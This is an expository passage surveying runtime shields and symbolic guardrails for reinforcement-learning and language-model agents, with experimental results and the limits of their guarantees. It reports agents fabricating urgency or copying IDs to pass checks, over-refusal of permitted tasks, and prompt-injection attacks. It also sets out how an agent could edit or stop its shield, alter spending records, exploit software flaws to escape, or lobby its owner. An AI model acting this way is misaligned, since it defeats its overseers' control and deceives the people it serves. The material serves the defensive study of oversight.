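For a liveness property such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that blocks only actions that would make success impossible. For example, it would stop the drone from draining its battery on the way, but it wouldn't make the drone go to the destination.

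To guarantee arrival, the designer needs an assumption about the agent. One such assumption is that the agent explores *ε-greedily*, taking a random action with a small fixed probability ε at every step. If the destination always remains reachable, the agent will eventually take a sequence of actions that leads there.

This may take an extremely long time. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are four actions, and the destination is ten moves away. If the policy never chooses a move towards it, each of the ten moves has to come from exploration, which picks it with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The chance of making all ten in a row is about one in ten quadrillion. Designers also usually switch exploration off after training, and then the assumption no longer holds.

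Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the agent towards the goal at some point. Könighofer and colleagues note that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have succeeded on its own a little later. The designer can assign penalties to interference and to violations and weigh them against each other, or set a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property. The rule with a deadline forbids some runs that would have succeeded just after it.

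### Repairing rules when their assumptions fail

Whether a goal stays within reach also depends on what the environment does. A type of formula called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", makes the assumptions about this explicit. It has the form

assumptions → guarantees,

where both sides may contain starting conditions, rules about single steps, and goals of the form G F *g*, meaning that *g* happens again and again. An algorithm can find a controller for such a formula in polynomial time, whereas full temporal logic requires doubly exponential time.

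Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use these formulas to repair a shield while the agent is acting. Their main example is a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. The original formula assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules conflict and the formula no longer determines what the shield should do.

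The repair has four steps:

1. A checker detects that the environment has broken an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A solver checks whether a controller can still meet the guarantees. If not, the solver works out how the environment could defeat them, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees.
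4. The solver computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The researchers also wanted high water to always clear eventually. The solver showed that no controller could guarantee this, since the methane might never go away. They therefore assumed that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row again and again. Even then, they prove only that the shield keeps the goal achievable, and they state that the shield does not enforce the goal.

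They trained learners under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine that violated it. "Success" in the table means keeping the repaired rules:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in testing | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
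| Learner with a fixed shield that allows any action in a conflict | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The self-repairing shield followed the rules with little loss of reward. Two learners with limits on average cost succeeded throughout training but in only about 1% of tests.

In a test on *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. Learners with a self-repairing shield never ran out of oxygen in testing, while those with shields based on the original rules almost always did. The repaired shield kept the oxygen rule but dropped the goal of reaching some divers. Average reward with the self-repairing shield fell from 225 in training to 59 in testing, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen rule from the start.

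Each test involved only one kind of broken assumption. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that repairs could become slow for large sets of rules. Pausing the agent is safe only if the situation doesn't become dangerous in the meantime. In a mine, for example, water keeps rising while the pump's controller is paused.

### When the rules forbid every action

The theorem about repairs guarantees that a controller can meet the new rules and that they are no stricter than the old ones. It doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would also resolve the conflict, but it could blow up the mine. Somebody has to decide that flooding is the better outcome, ideally beforehand.

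Halting monitors rarely have this problem. Schneider shows that several of them running together enforce all their rules, since any one of them can stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues found exactly one computable safety property that no monitor can enforce, the rule that forbids every run, including one where nothing happens. The pump's shield is in a similar position when methane and high water occur together, because running the pump and leaving it off each break a rule.

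If the environment model includes the conflict, the designer learns of it before the agent starts. If the model leaves it out, the shield may end up with an empty list of allowed actions during a run. It then needs an answer that someone chose in advance:

| What the shield does | What someone must already have decided |
|---|---|
| Takes a fixed fallback action | Which action is least bad in each situation |
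| Gives up the least important rule | The order of importance |
| Breaks as few rules as possible | Whether all violations count equally |
| Asks a person | Who answers, and what happens in the meantime |
| Lets the agent choose | That the agent may break any of the rules |

In the mine, letting the agent choose led to a success rate of 0%. A designer may get this result without ever considering the question if the software lets actions through when it finds no safe one.

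### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a shop's agent gives one customer a refund and refuses one to another customer with the same complaint. Together, the two conversations break the rule "treat like customers alike", but neither breaks it alone, so detecting the violation requires comparing them.

An ordinary rule is a set of allowed runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of allowed systems, where each system is the set of all runs it can produce. "The average response time in each run is under one second" is an ordinary rule. "The average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A limit on the probability of harm is also a rule about all possible runs.

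Secrecy is another example, because whether an agent's answer reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have answered if the secret had been different. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives rules about knowledge and robustness as further examples.

Blocking actions can even cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Blocking the first two options breaks that rule, because the system then always outputs the secret. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing runs never breaks one.

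A monitor can enforce some hyperproperties if it has access to several runs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) considers a service that helps two people sign a contract. If two sessions are identical up to the request for the signed contract, the service must not give it to Bob in one and refuse it to Alice in the other. When a known number of sessions run in parallel, the monitor can solve a game over all of them and correct outputs where necessary.

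If sessions run one after another without limit, the monitor can't change the finished ones, and no algorithm solves the enforcement problem in every case. Coenen and colleagues give algorithms for two easier versions. One guarantees only that the rest of the current session is correct, and the other handles only safety properties. In the shop, a monitor with a record of past cases could require the second refund because the agent had granted the first, but this would commit the shop to its first decision even if it was a mistake.

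*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) presents monitors that detect inconsistencies by comparing each new decision with past decisions on similar inputs. The rule they check is weaker than equal treatment of all possible customers, because it covers only customers who have appeared.

Rules about groups can be easier to enforce, because a designer can treat a long series of decisions as a single run. *Fairness Shields* (2024) introduces shields that keep the bias between groups below a threshold. The guarantee holds in every run over a fixed number of decisions. If the rule must hold again after each new period, the guarantee requires an assumption about how rarely members of each group appear. In most experiments the shields reduced usefulness only slightly, though the reduction grew as the threshold became stricter. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger,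 Karimi and colleagues, 2025) estimate after each decision how biased the system has been, with a bound on the error, but they don't correct the decisions.

### Rules whose terms no program can compute

All these results assume that a program can determine whether the basic facts in a rule are true. No sensor measures "harm" or "consent", and no known program can reliably compute them from a record of actions. A designer has to replace such terms with something a program can check, and the guarantee then covers only the replacement.

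Even ordinary words in a rule need careful definition. Schneider discusses the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor enforces this rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be hard to find.

That rule is a substitute for the rule that the program must not leak what it has read. Whether a program leaks depends on how its possible runs compare, so a halting monitor can't enforce the no-leak rule exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule that also prevents leaks, but then a program that has read something as harmless as a lunch menu can't send any messages. In the extreme case, a rule that allows no actions would prevent every leak but make the program useless.

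A looser substitute leaves the program more freedom but misses some violations. Many substitutes are too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Suppose a shield lets an agent share a customer's data only after the customer has clicked "I agree". That rule is too strict for a customer who agreed by phone and too loose for one who clicked without understanding the question. The shield can guarantee that the agent never shares data without a click, but not that the customer consented.

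A neural network could estimate whether a message is harmful, but the shield would then inherit the network's mistakes, as with the vision systems discussed earlier. Schneider suggests checking a formal rule against its purpose by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios or building a prototype. These checks can reveal a formal rule that doesn't serve its purpose, but only in the cases someone thinks to examine.

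## How well do symbolic rule layers work over language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to search a booking database, transfer money or run a computer command. The model acts as the policy, reading the conversation and the results of earlier calls and then writing the next call as text. Companies often put their rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. A *symbolic guardrail* instead uses ordinary program code to check each call against the rules before the call runs.

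### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel a certain kind of ticket only within 24 hours of booking. A customer who booked last week asks the airline's agent to cancel the ticket and claims to have booked this morning.

1. The language model believes the customer and writes a call that contains the name of the cancellation tool and the reservation number.
2. The software around the language model intercepts the call and passes it to the guardrail.
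3. The guardrail looks up the reservation in the database and compares the booking date with the rule.
4. If the rule allowed the cancellation, the tool would now run. Here the guardrail rejects the call, and the language model receives a message with the reason in place of the tool's result. Some guardrails can also pause and ask a person to decide.
5. The language model reads the message and proposes something else.

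Without a guardrail, a cancellation that breaks the airline's rules might go through unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists but not that the airline's rules allow the cancellation. With GPT-4o mini, an old and small language model, 78% of the failures left a wrong entry in the database without any error message.

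This arrangement resembles a post-shield, except that the guardrail usually rejects a bad action and leaves the language model to find another. More importantly, most of these guardrails have no environment model. They guarantee that no forbidden call goes through, as long as the code implements the rules correctly and checks every call. A classical shield also keeps the agent out of states where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule.

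Suppose a rule requires a customer who needs to fly to have a ticket by the end of the conversation. The agent cancels the customer's old ticket, which no rule forbids at that point, and then finds that every other flight is full. A shield whose environment model allowed for full flights would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had booked a new seat.

The guarantee also depends on what happens when the checking code fails. Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that a bug in the guardrail doesn't block legitimate work, but the same bug could let a forbidden call through.

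### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know another Bob. The rule reads roughly as follows:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
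- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to confirm.

The other possible responses are to stop the task, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The last guarantees nothing, because the language model still makes the decision.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. One controlled a robot that received dangerous household instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in any one category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which let the robot pour only onto things listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law.

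The third agent wrote and ran computer programs. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run in response to risky instructions. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding these categories, the rules flagged 91%.

These results are less general than they look, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Program code is also harder to check than a bank transfer. A guardrail can search a program for a particular delete command, but the program could delete a file in many other ways. Schneider's rule about sending messages had the same problem.

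Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Checking the rules took at most about 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the programming agent took 25 seconds.

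### Rules about the order of calls

Many company rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "no refund before approval". AgentSpec's checks can read the run so far, but someone has to program each one separately. For their system ContrAgent, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026) write the rules in temporal logic and turn them into automata, as shield designers do.

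A *contract* consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a company service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent issues refunds only after approval and never above $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call.

A game-based shield may allow any action once the environment breaks an assumption. ContrAgent instead reports which side broke the contract and can withhold the offending input or tool result from the agent. Withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

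Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Some of the tasks were requests that the rules forbid. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the average results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
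| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many legitimate requests, and the second language model made this worse. These refusals became more common as the number of rules grew. On permitted tasks where ten or more rules applied, the prompted agent completed 18%, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its checks don't depend on the language model.

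The contracts can enforce only the rules they contain. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the rules, the contracts caught about 75%. The researchers traced the rest to gaps in the contracts, not to errors in checking them.

They also used contracts to grade finished runs in τ²-bench, which counts a task as a success if the database ends up correct. Claude 3.7, an older model, succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of these tasks. Most of the violations were of a minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rose to between 19% and 59%.

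### Looking ahead with a game

ContrAgent rejects a call once a violation has become permanent, but it doesn't work out how tools might respond to later calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for those responses with a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. An algorithm then marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. This makes MENTOR the closest of these systems to a classical shield.

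In the MENTOR paper's example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule with a suggestion to check the distance. If the distance turns out to be 700 km, a flight is allowed, but MENTOR still blocks business class unless the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

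MENTOR also marks the calls that advance the task. If the agent tries to finish before it has booked the trip, MENTOR blocks the attempt and returns a reminder of the remaining duty, up to a limit on the number of calls. So the agent can't satisfy the rules by doing nothing, although it may still fail to book the trip.

The game is exact, but language models supply its inputs. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into logic, and another language model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with what the logical rules imply, and the translation is revised until the two agree or the process reaches a limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. During a task, another language model extracts facts from the user's request and from any tool results written in ordinary language. If it records a distance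 of 300 km as more than 500 km, MENTOR will allow a flight that the manual forbids.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. Their main tests covered four domains in a benchmark they built themselves. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 62% to 77% in its best domain and from 21% to 40% in its worst. Haiku 4.5 improved from 64% to 72% and from 23% to 26%. On banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't correct what an agent writes to a customer.

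### Learned predictions

A guardrail can use a learned prediction of how the environment behaves when nobody can write down the rules. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that blocking an action is not always safe. In their example, a language model steers a car at a constant 10 m/s towards an obstacle about 26 m away. A guardrail that only refuses a bad steering command leaves the car on course to hit the obstacle in under three seconds.

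Their guardrail scores each situation with a *margin*, which is positive while things are safe and negative once harm has occurred. For the car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it could be the amount by which the user's bank balance exceeds the monthly cost of living. The value of a state *z* is

V(*z*) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin),

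which is the smallest margin that the most careful policy would ever reach from that state. If V(*z*) is negative, no policy can avoid harm. The states where it is zero or positive correspond to the winning region of a safety game.

Pandya and colleagues train a small language model to estimate this value by reinforcement learning in a simulator. When the model predicts that a proposed action will lead to harm, a fallback policy learned in the same training takes over, much like a backup controller. The guardrail can work with different agents without access to their internals. In simulated driving, online shopping and advice to a human driver, they report that it predicted harm more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without reducing task performance. But the value is an estimate, so no theorem guarantees that harm never occurs.

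Xiao and colleagues mention a related system, ProbGuard, which learns how an agent tends to behave and intervenes when its estimate of future risk passes a threshold.

### When a language model applies the rules

In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) give language models a larger role. ShieldAgent is itself an agent that checks another agent's actions. GPT-4o first extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and the EU's AI Act, translates them into temporal logic and splits vague rules into more specific ones. The system then groups the rules by the actions they concern.

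When the monitored agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and plans how to check them. It uses tools, including two specially trained neural networks, to decide whether each fact in the rules is true. A conventional program then tests whether the action breaks any rule.

A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action, however. Each rule has a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. ShieldAgent allows an action if

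P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε,

where each probability increases with the total weight of the rules satisfied in that case, and ε is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose one rule says to delete customers' data when they ask and has a weight of 2, while another forbids deletion without written confirmation and has a weight of 1. A customer asks by phone. Deleting the data satisfies only the first rule, and keeping it satisfies only the second. The probabilities are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27, so with a threshold of 0, ShieldAgent allows the deletion even though it breaks the second rule.

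Chen and colleagues weighted the extracted rules because some may be wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely could block too many safe actions. They tested the system on recorded runs of web agents, many of them under attack. It classified about 91% of the runs correctly, raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs, and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. It took just over 30 seconds per run, about half as long as the most similar earlier system.

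ShieldAgent also advised a web agent during its tasks. The share of completed tasks that followed the rules rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map website. This was better than any alternative tested, but many completed tasks still broke a rule.

Chen and colleagues describe ShieldAgent as enforcing explicit rules through logical reasoning and formal verification. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They class it as still probabilistic because it relies on language models to retrieve rules and carry out the checks. Xiao and colleagues also class it as probabilistic.

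The critics are right about the guarantee, because formal verification shows only that a conclusion follows from the facts and rules supplied. Here, a neural network may get the facts wrong, and other rules may override one with a low weight. MENTOR may also get facts wrong when it has to interpret text, but it has no weights that let one rule override another. AgentSpec and ContrAgent can also use a language model to write their rules, but people can review the rules before use, and ordinary code then applies them.

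### Which rules can program code check?

Hong and colleagues investigated how often a symbolic guardrail is possible at all. They searched for benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents and found 80. They then recorded what rules, if any, each benchmark gives the agent:

| Rules given to the agent | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 |
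| Only general goals | 14 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for all the agent's tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **55** | **25** |

A domain-specific agent, such as an airline's booking assistant, has a fixed range of tasks and tools. A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of work, often with access to files, a command line and the internet. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent concern domain-specific agents.

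A typical general goal is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe". Many benchmarks state no goal at all and expect the agent to use common sense. Hong and colleagues found one benchmark in which the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but should answer an almost identical question in another task, so no consistent rule could satisfy both.

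They then examined individual rules from three sources: the airline tasks in τ²-bench, an in-car voice assistant called CAR-bench, and an assistant for medical records called MedAgentBench. The medical benchmark had no safety rules of its own, so language models generated them, partly through an automated hazard analysis. After removing sentences that weren't rules about the agent's behaviour, the researchers had 126 requirements and judged that program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%:

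| Source | Requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |

The share was 86% (59 of 69) for the two sets of rules that people wrote and 60% for the generated medical rules.

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple methods. The most common was to check a call's arguments before running it, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others were to reject calls in the wrong format, to have code rather than the language model ask the user for confirmation, and to replace the agent's wording with a fixed message. The other five, all from the medical set, needed temporal rules or a way to track where information goes.

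Code could not enforce rules about tone, rules against making things up, rules that need common sense, or some rules about the order of a conversation. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would wrongly refuse customers who ask in other words. As with consent in the previous section, the designer has to decide whether the check is close enough to the original rule.

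### Do guardrails make agents less useful?

Hong and colleagues built guardrails for the enforceable requirements and ran the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails. For the medical assistant, they implemented 23 of the 34 and left out the rest, mostly because those required medical knowledge they didn't have. In every test, the agent had the full rules in its prompt.

| Test | Language model | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
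|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, with a user trying to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every row. This was guaranteed by construction, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails check, and the guardrails reject every call that breaks one. The rate therefore doesn't measure compliance with the 33 requirements that code could not enforce. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so some violations may have remained.

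Without guardrails, GPT-5 broke enforceable rules in at least a fifth of ordinary tasks, even though it had been given the rules. Adding guardrails did not reduce task success in any test. The increases in task success were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline assistant.

Reddy and colleagues found a larger improvement on the airline tasks with only four checks, which they call *gates*. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same increase. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, where the user lies to get a forbidden cancellation, the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with gates and at most once in 16 without them.

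Not all the gates were useful. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. A gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were legitimate. Program code applies a rule the same way every time, so a badly coded rule repeats the same error.

Gates also help only if the tools don't already check the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools do check them, and success fell slightly with gates, from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be due to chance, although a mistake in one gate also contributed.

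The four airline gates raised the success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they didn't repeat the experiment and the uncertainty range for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. This result and MENTOR's results for GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 indicate that guardrails still helped some models released after GPT-5. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models may break fewer rules, which would reduce the guardrails' measured benefit but not change the guarantee.

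### How agents react to a blocked call

The learners in an earlier section changed their policies after a shield overruled them. A language-model agent usually doesn't learn this way during a task, but it reads the rejection message, which can change what it does next.

Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails can improve task success because the agent learns what was wrong while it can still choose another action, instead of making a forbidden change and finishing with the wrong result. Reddy and colleagues point out that part of the improvement they measured may come from the information in the guardrail's message, and not from the block alone. They didn't test messages that gave no reason for the block.

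Some agents don't recover after a rule blocks an action. In one of the airline tasks, the gates repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, and it never completed the task. In the healthcare tasks of Xiao and colleagues, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a rejection, although it could have. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated a blocked call when the guardrail gave no advice about what to do instead.

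MENTOR's advice helped most agents, but Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow it. If a model's internal probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can set the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raise the probability of useful ones while the model is writing a tool call. This increased Llama 3.1's results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% in the four main domains. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable individually may break a rule in combination.

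An agent may also supply false information that makes a forbidden call look acceptable. In the travel example, agents without a guardrail often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. A guardrail that relied on the agent's statement of urgency would have allowed these bookings. MENTOR instead determines urgency from the user's original request.

The same problem can affect simpler checks. To verify that a ticket belongs to the customer, Hong and colleagues have the agent include the customer's ID in the call, and the guardrail compares that ID with the one on the ticket. This proves ownership only if other code ensures that the ID in the call belongs to the person in the conversation. Otherwise, the agent could copy the ID from the ticket.

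### What the record of a run must contain

A rule such as "delete nothing without approval" requires a reliable record of approvals. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing records are good enough. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside the company. They applied an existing monitoring program to recorded runs from several benchmarks.

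The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in the STAC benchmark and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another benchmark, AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79% of the harmless runs because those tasks included paying bills.

The rules performed poorly because the records contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs had one, and only six of the STAC runs did. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore became "no transfer", which a keyword search could have enforced. None of the benchmarks recorded when each action happened, so rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" were impossible to test.

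More specific rules did better where the records contained the necessary information. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that flagged only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared in earlier account data. The change reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%.

Such a rule is safe only if an attacker can't alter the history it relies on. An agent's history includes emails and web pages that other people wrote, and text in them may make an unknown recipient look familiar. Kekatos and colleagues tried attacks of this kind and prevented them by trusting only the results of lookups the agent itself had made. This didn't reduce detection or cause more false alarms, but it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the database the agent consulted.

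Xiao and colleagues got better results on AgentDojo by giving ContrAgent more information. Across 22 language models, its contracts would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, while wrongly blocking 0.8% of legitimate work. However, the researchers took the list of legitimate recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's solutions, and a company would have to get that information elsewhere. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call, and some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

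Kekatos and colleagues propose giving every recorded event twelve fields, including the time, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. But more fields alone would not be enough. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve an action. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything, and in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs the user explicitly gives permission before a change.

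## Where do the guarantees stop for open-ended agents?

The guardrails in the previous section work best for agents with a short list of tools and a written rulebook, such as an airline's booking assistant. An *open-ended agent* has neither, because nobody fixes its tasks, tools and surroundings in advance. Hong and colleagues found almost no verifiable rules in benchmarks for general-purpose agents. A company can still put a shield around such an agent, but the shield's guarantee depends on five conditions:

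1. Every action with consequences passes through the shield.
2. The environment model covers everything that bears on the rule.
3. The rule uses only terms that the shield can evaluate.
4. The agent always has a safe action.
5. The agent can't alter the shield or the information the shield relies on.

A drone in a simulated grid meets all five easily.

### An agent with a shell, a browser and a budget

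Suppose an agent runs a small online shop's website. It can browse the web, run commands on the shop's server through a shell, and spend the shop's money. The shop gives it three rules: spend no more than £500 a month, never destroy the only copy of an order, and never harm a customer.

The drone can only choose one of four moves, so a shield that checks each move checks everything the drone does. The shop's agent can type one command that starts a program, and the program may then change thousands of files. The agent can also schedule a job to run in the middle of the night. To judge such a command, the shield would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, and no algorithm can do this in every case. The agent can also get around the shield through the browser, where an ordinary click can spend money if the shop's card details are stored.

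The shop can fix much of this by moving the checkpoints. The operating system can check every file change, whichever program makes it, and the shop can take the card out of the browser so that all payments go through one payment tool. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a way to prove that such checkpoints enforce their rules whatever the AI does. The proof covers a formal description of the software, not the running program, and leaves out timing, hardware and *side channels* (unintended ways for information to get out). The paper therefore recommends also running the agent in a closed-off part of the computer and isolating its permissions.

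The environment model is a harder problem, even for the spending rule. Suppose the agent can rent extra servers for £20 per hour or part of an hour, and a request to stop them takes up to 90 minutes. Starting the servers then commits the shop to as much as £40, so to enforce a £500 limit the shield must forbid this once the agent has spent more than £460. A guardrail that only compared each charge with the remaining budget would let the agent start the servers at £470, and the second hour would take the total to £510. The £460 threshold is correct only until the provider raises its prices or takes longer to stop a server.

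*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can certify that an environment model of an open, changing world is complete. Testing can't prove completeness, because some conditions are unknown at the time of the test or arise only later. A formal description can't prove it either, because it is itself a model that may leave something out. Both methods can reveal omissions, which narrows the gap between the model and the world. For the shop's first two rules, the gap may be small enough to accept. For the third, the environment model would have to include the customers and everything that might hurt them.

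The rules also differ in whether a program can evaluate their terms. A program can add up pounds and usually check whether a second copy of an order exists. It can't evaluate "harm", one of the undefined terms discussed earlier, until the shop replaces it with something measurable. *Containment Verification* states this limit for its own method, which covers typed actions and system state but not whether the agent's messages are truthful or manipulative. A language model could translate the shop's rules into logic, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one may give false assurance.

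A safe action is easier to find for this agent than for a car at speed, because a program can usually stop. But stopping isn't always harmless. The rented servers keep costing money, and if the agent stops halfway through moving the order database, new orders may be lost. The shop can deal with both problems by using a prepaid card and making every change reversible. Even then, blocking bad actions doesn't ensure a good result. The survey's most consequential finding, by its own account, comes from a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which intercepting most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

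The last condition fails if the shield runs on the same server as the agent and the agent has administrator rights. The agent could edit the rules file, stop the shield, or change the records the shield uses to calculate spending. Some training methods give an agent a reason to do so (see the section on overrides). To guard against this, the shop can run the shield on a separate machine and have it read the balance directly from the bank.

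That separation depends on software, which has flaws. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Nora Ammann, 2026) describes AI models that reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities. One had gone unnoticed in Linux since 2003, and another had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that experts audit unusually carefully. An agent with that ability might escape its own enclosure. It could also use the browser to email the shop's owner and ask for a higher limit.

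| Condition | With an open shell and browser | With narrower tools |
|---|---|---|
| Every action with consequences passes through the shield | Fails | Holds for payments and files, but not for the effects of what the agent writes to people |
| The environment model covers what bears on the rule | Fails | Holds for spending and orders while suppliers and systems behave as described; fails for harm |
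| The shield can evaluate the rule's terms | Holds for spending, mostly holds for orders, fails for harm | The same |
| A safe action always exists | Usually holds, because the agent can stop | Holds if every change is reversible and costs are capped |
| The agent can't alter the shield or its inputs | Fails if they share a server | Holds unless the agent finds a flaw in the software or persuades a person |

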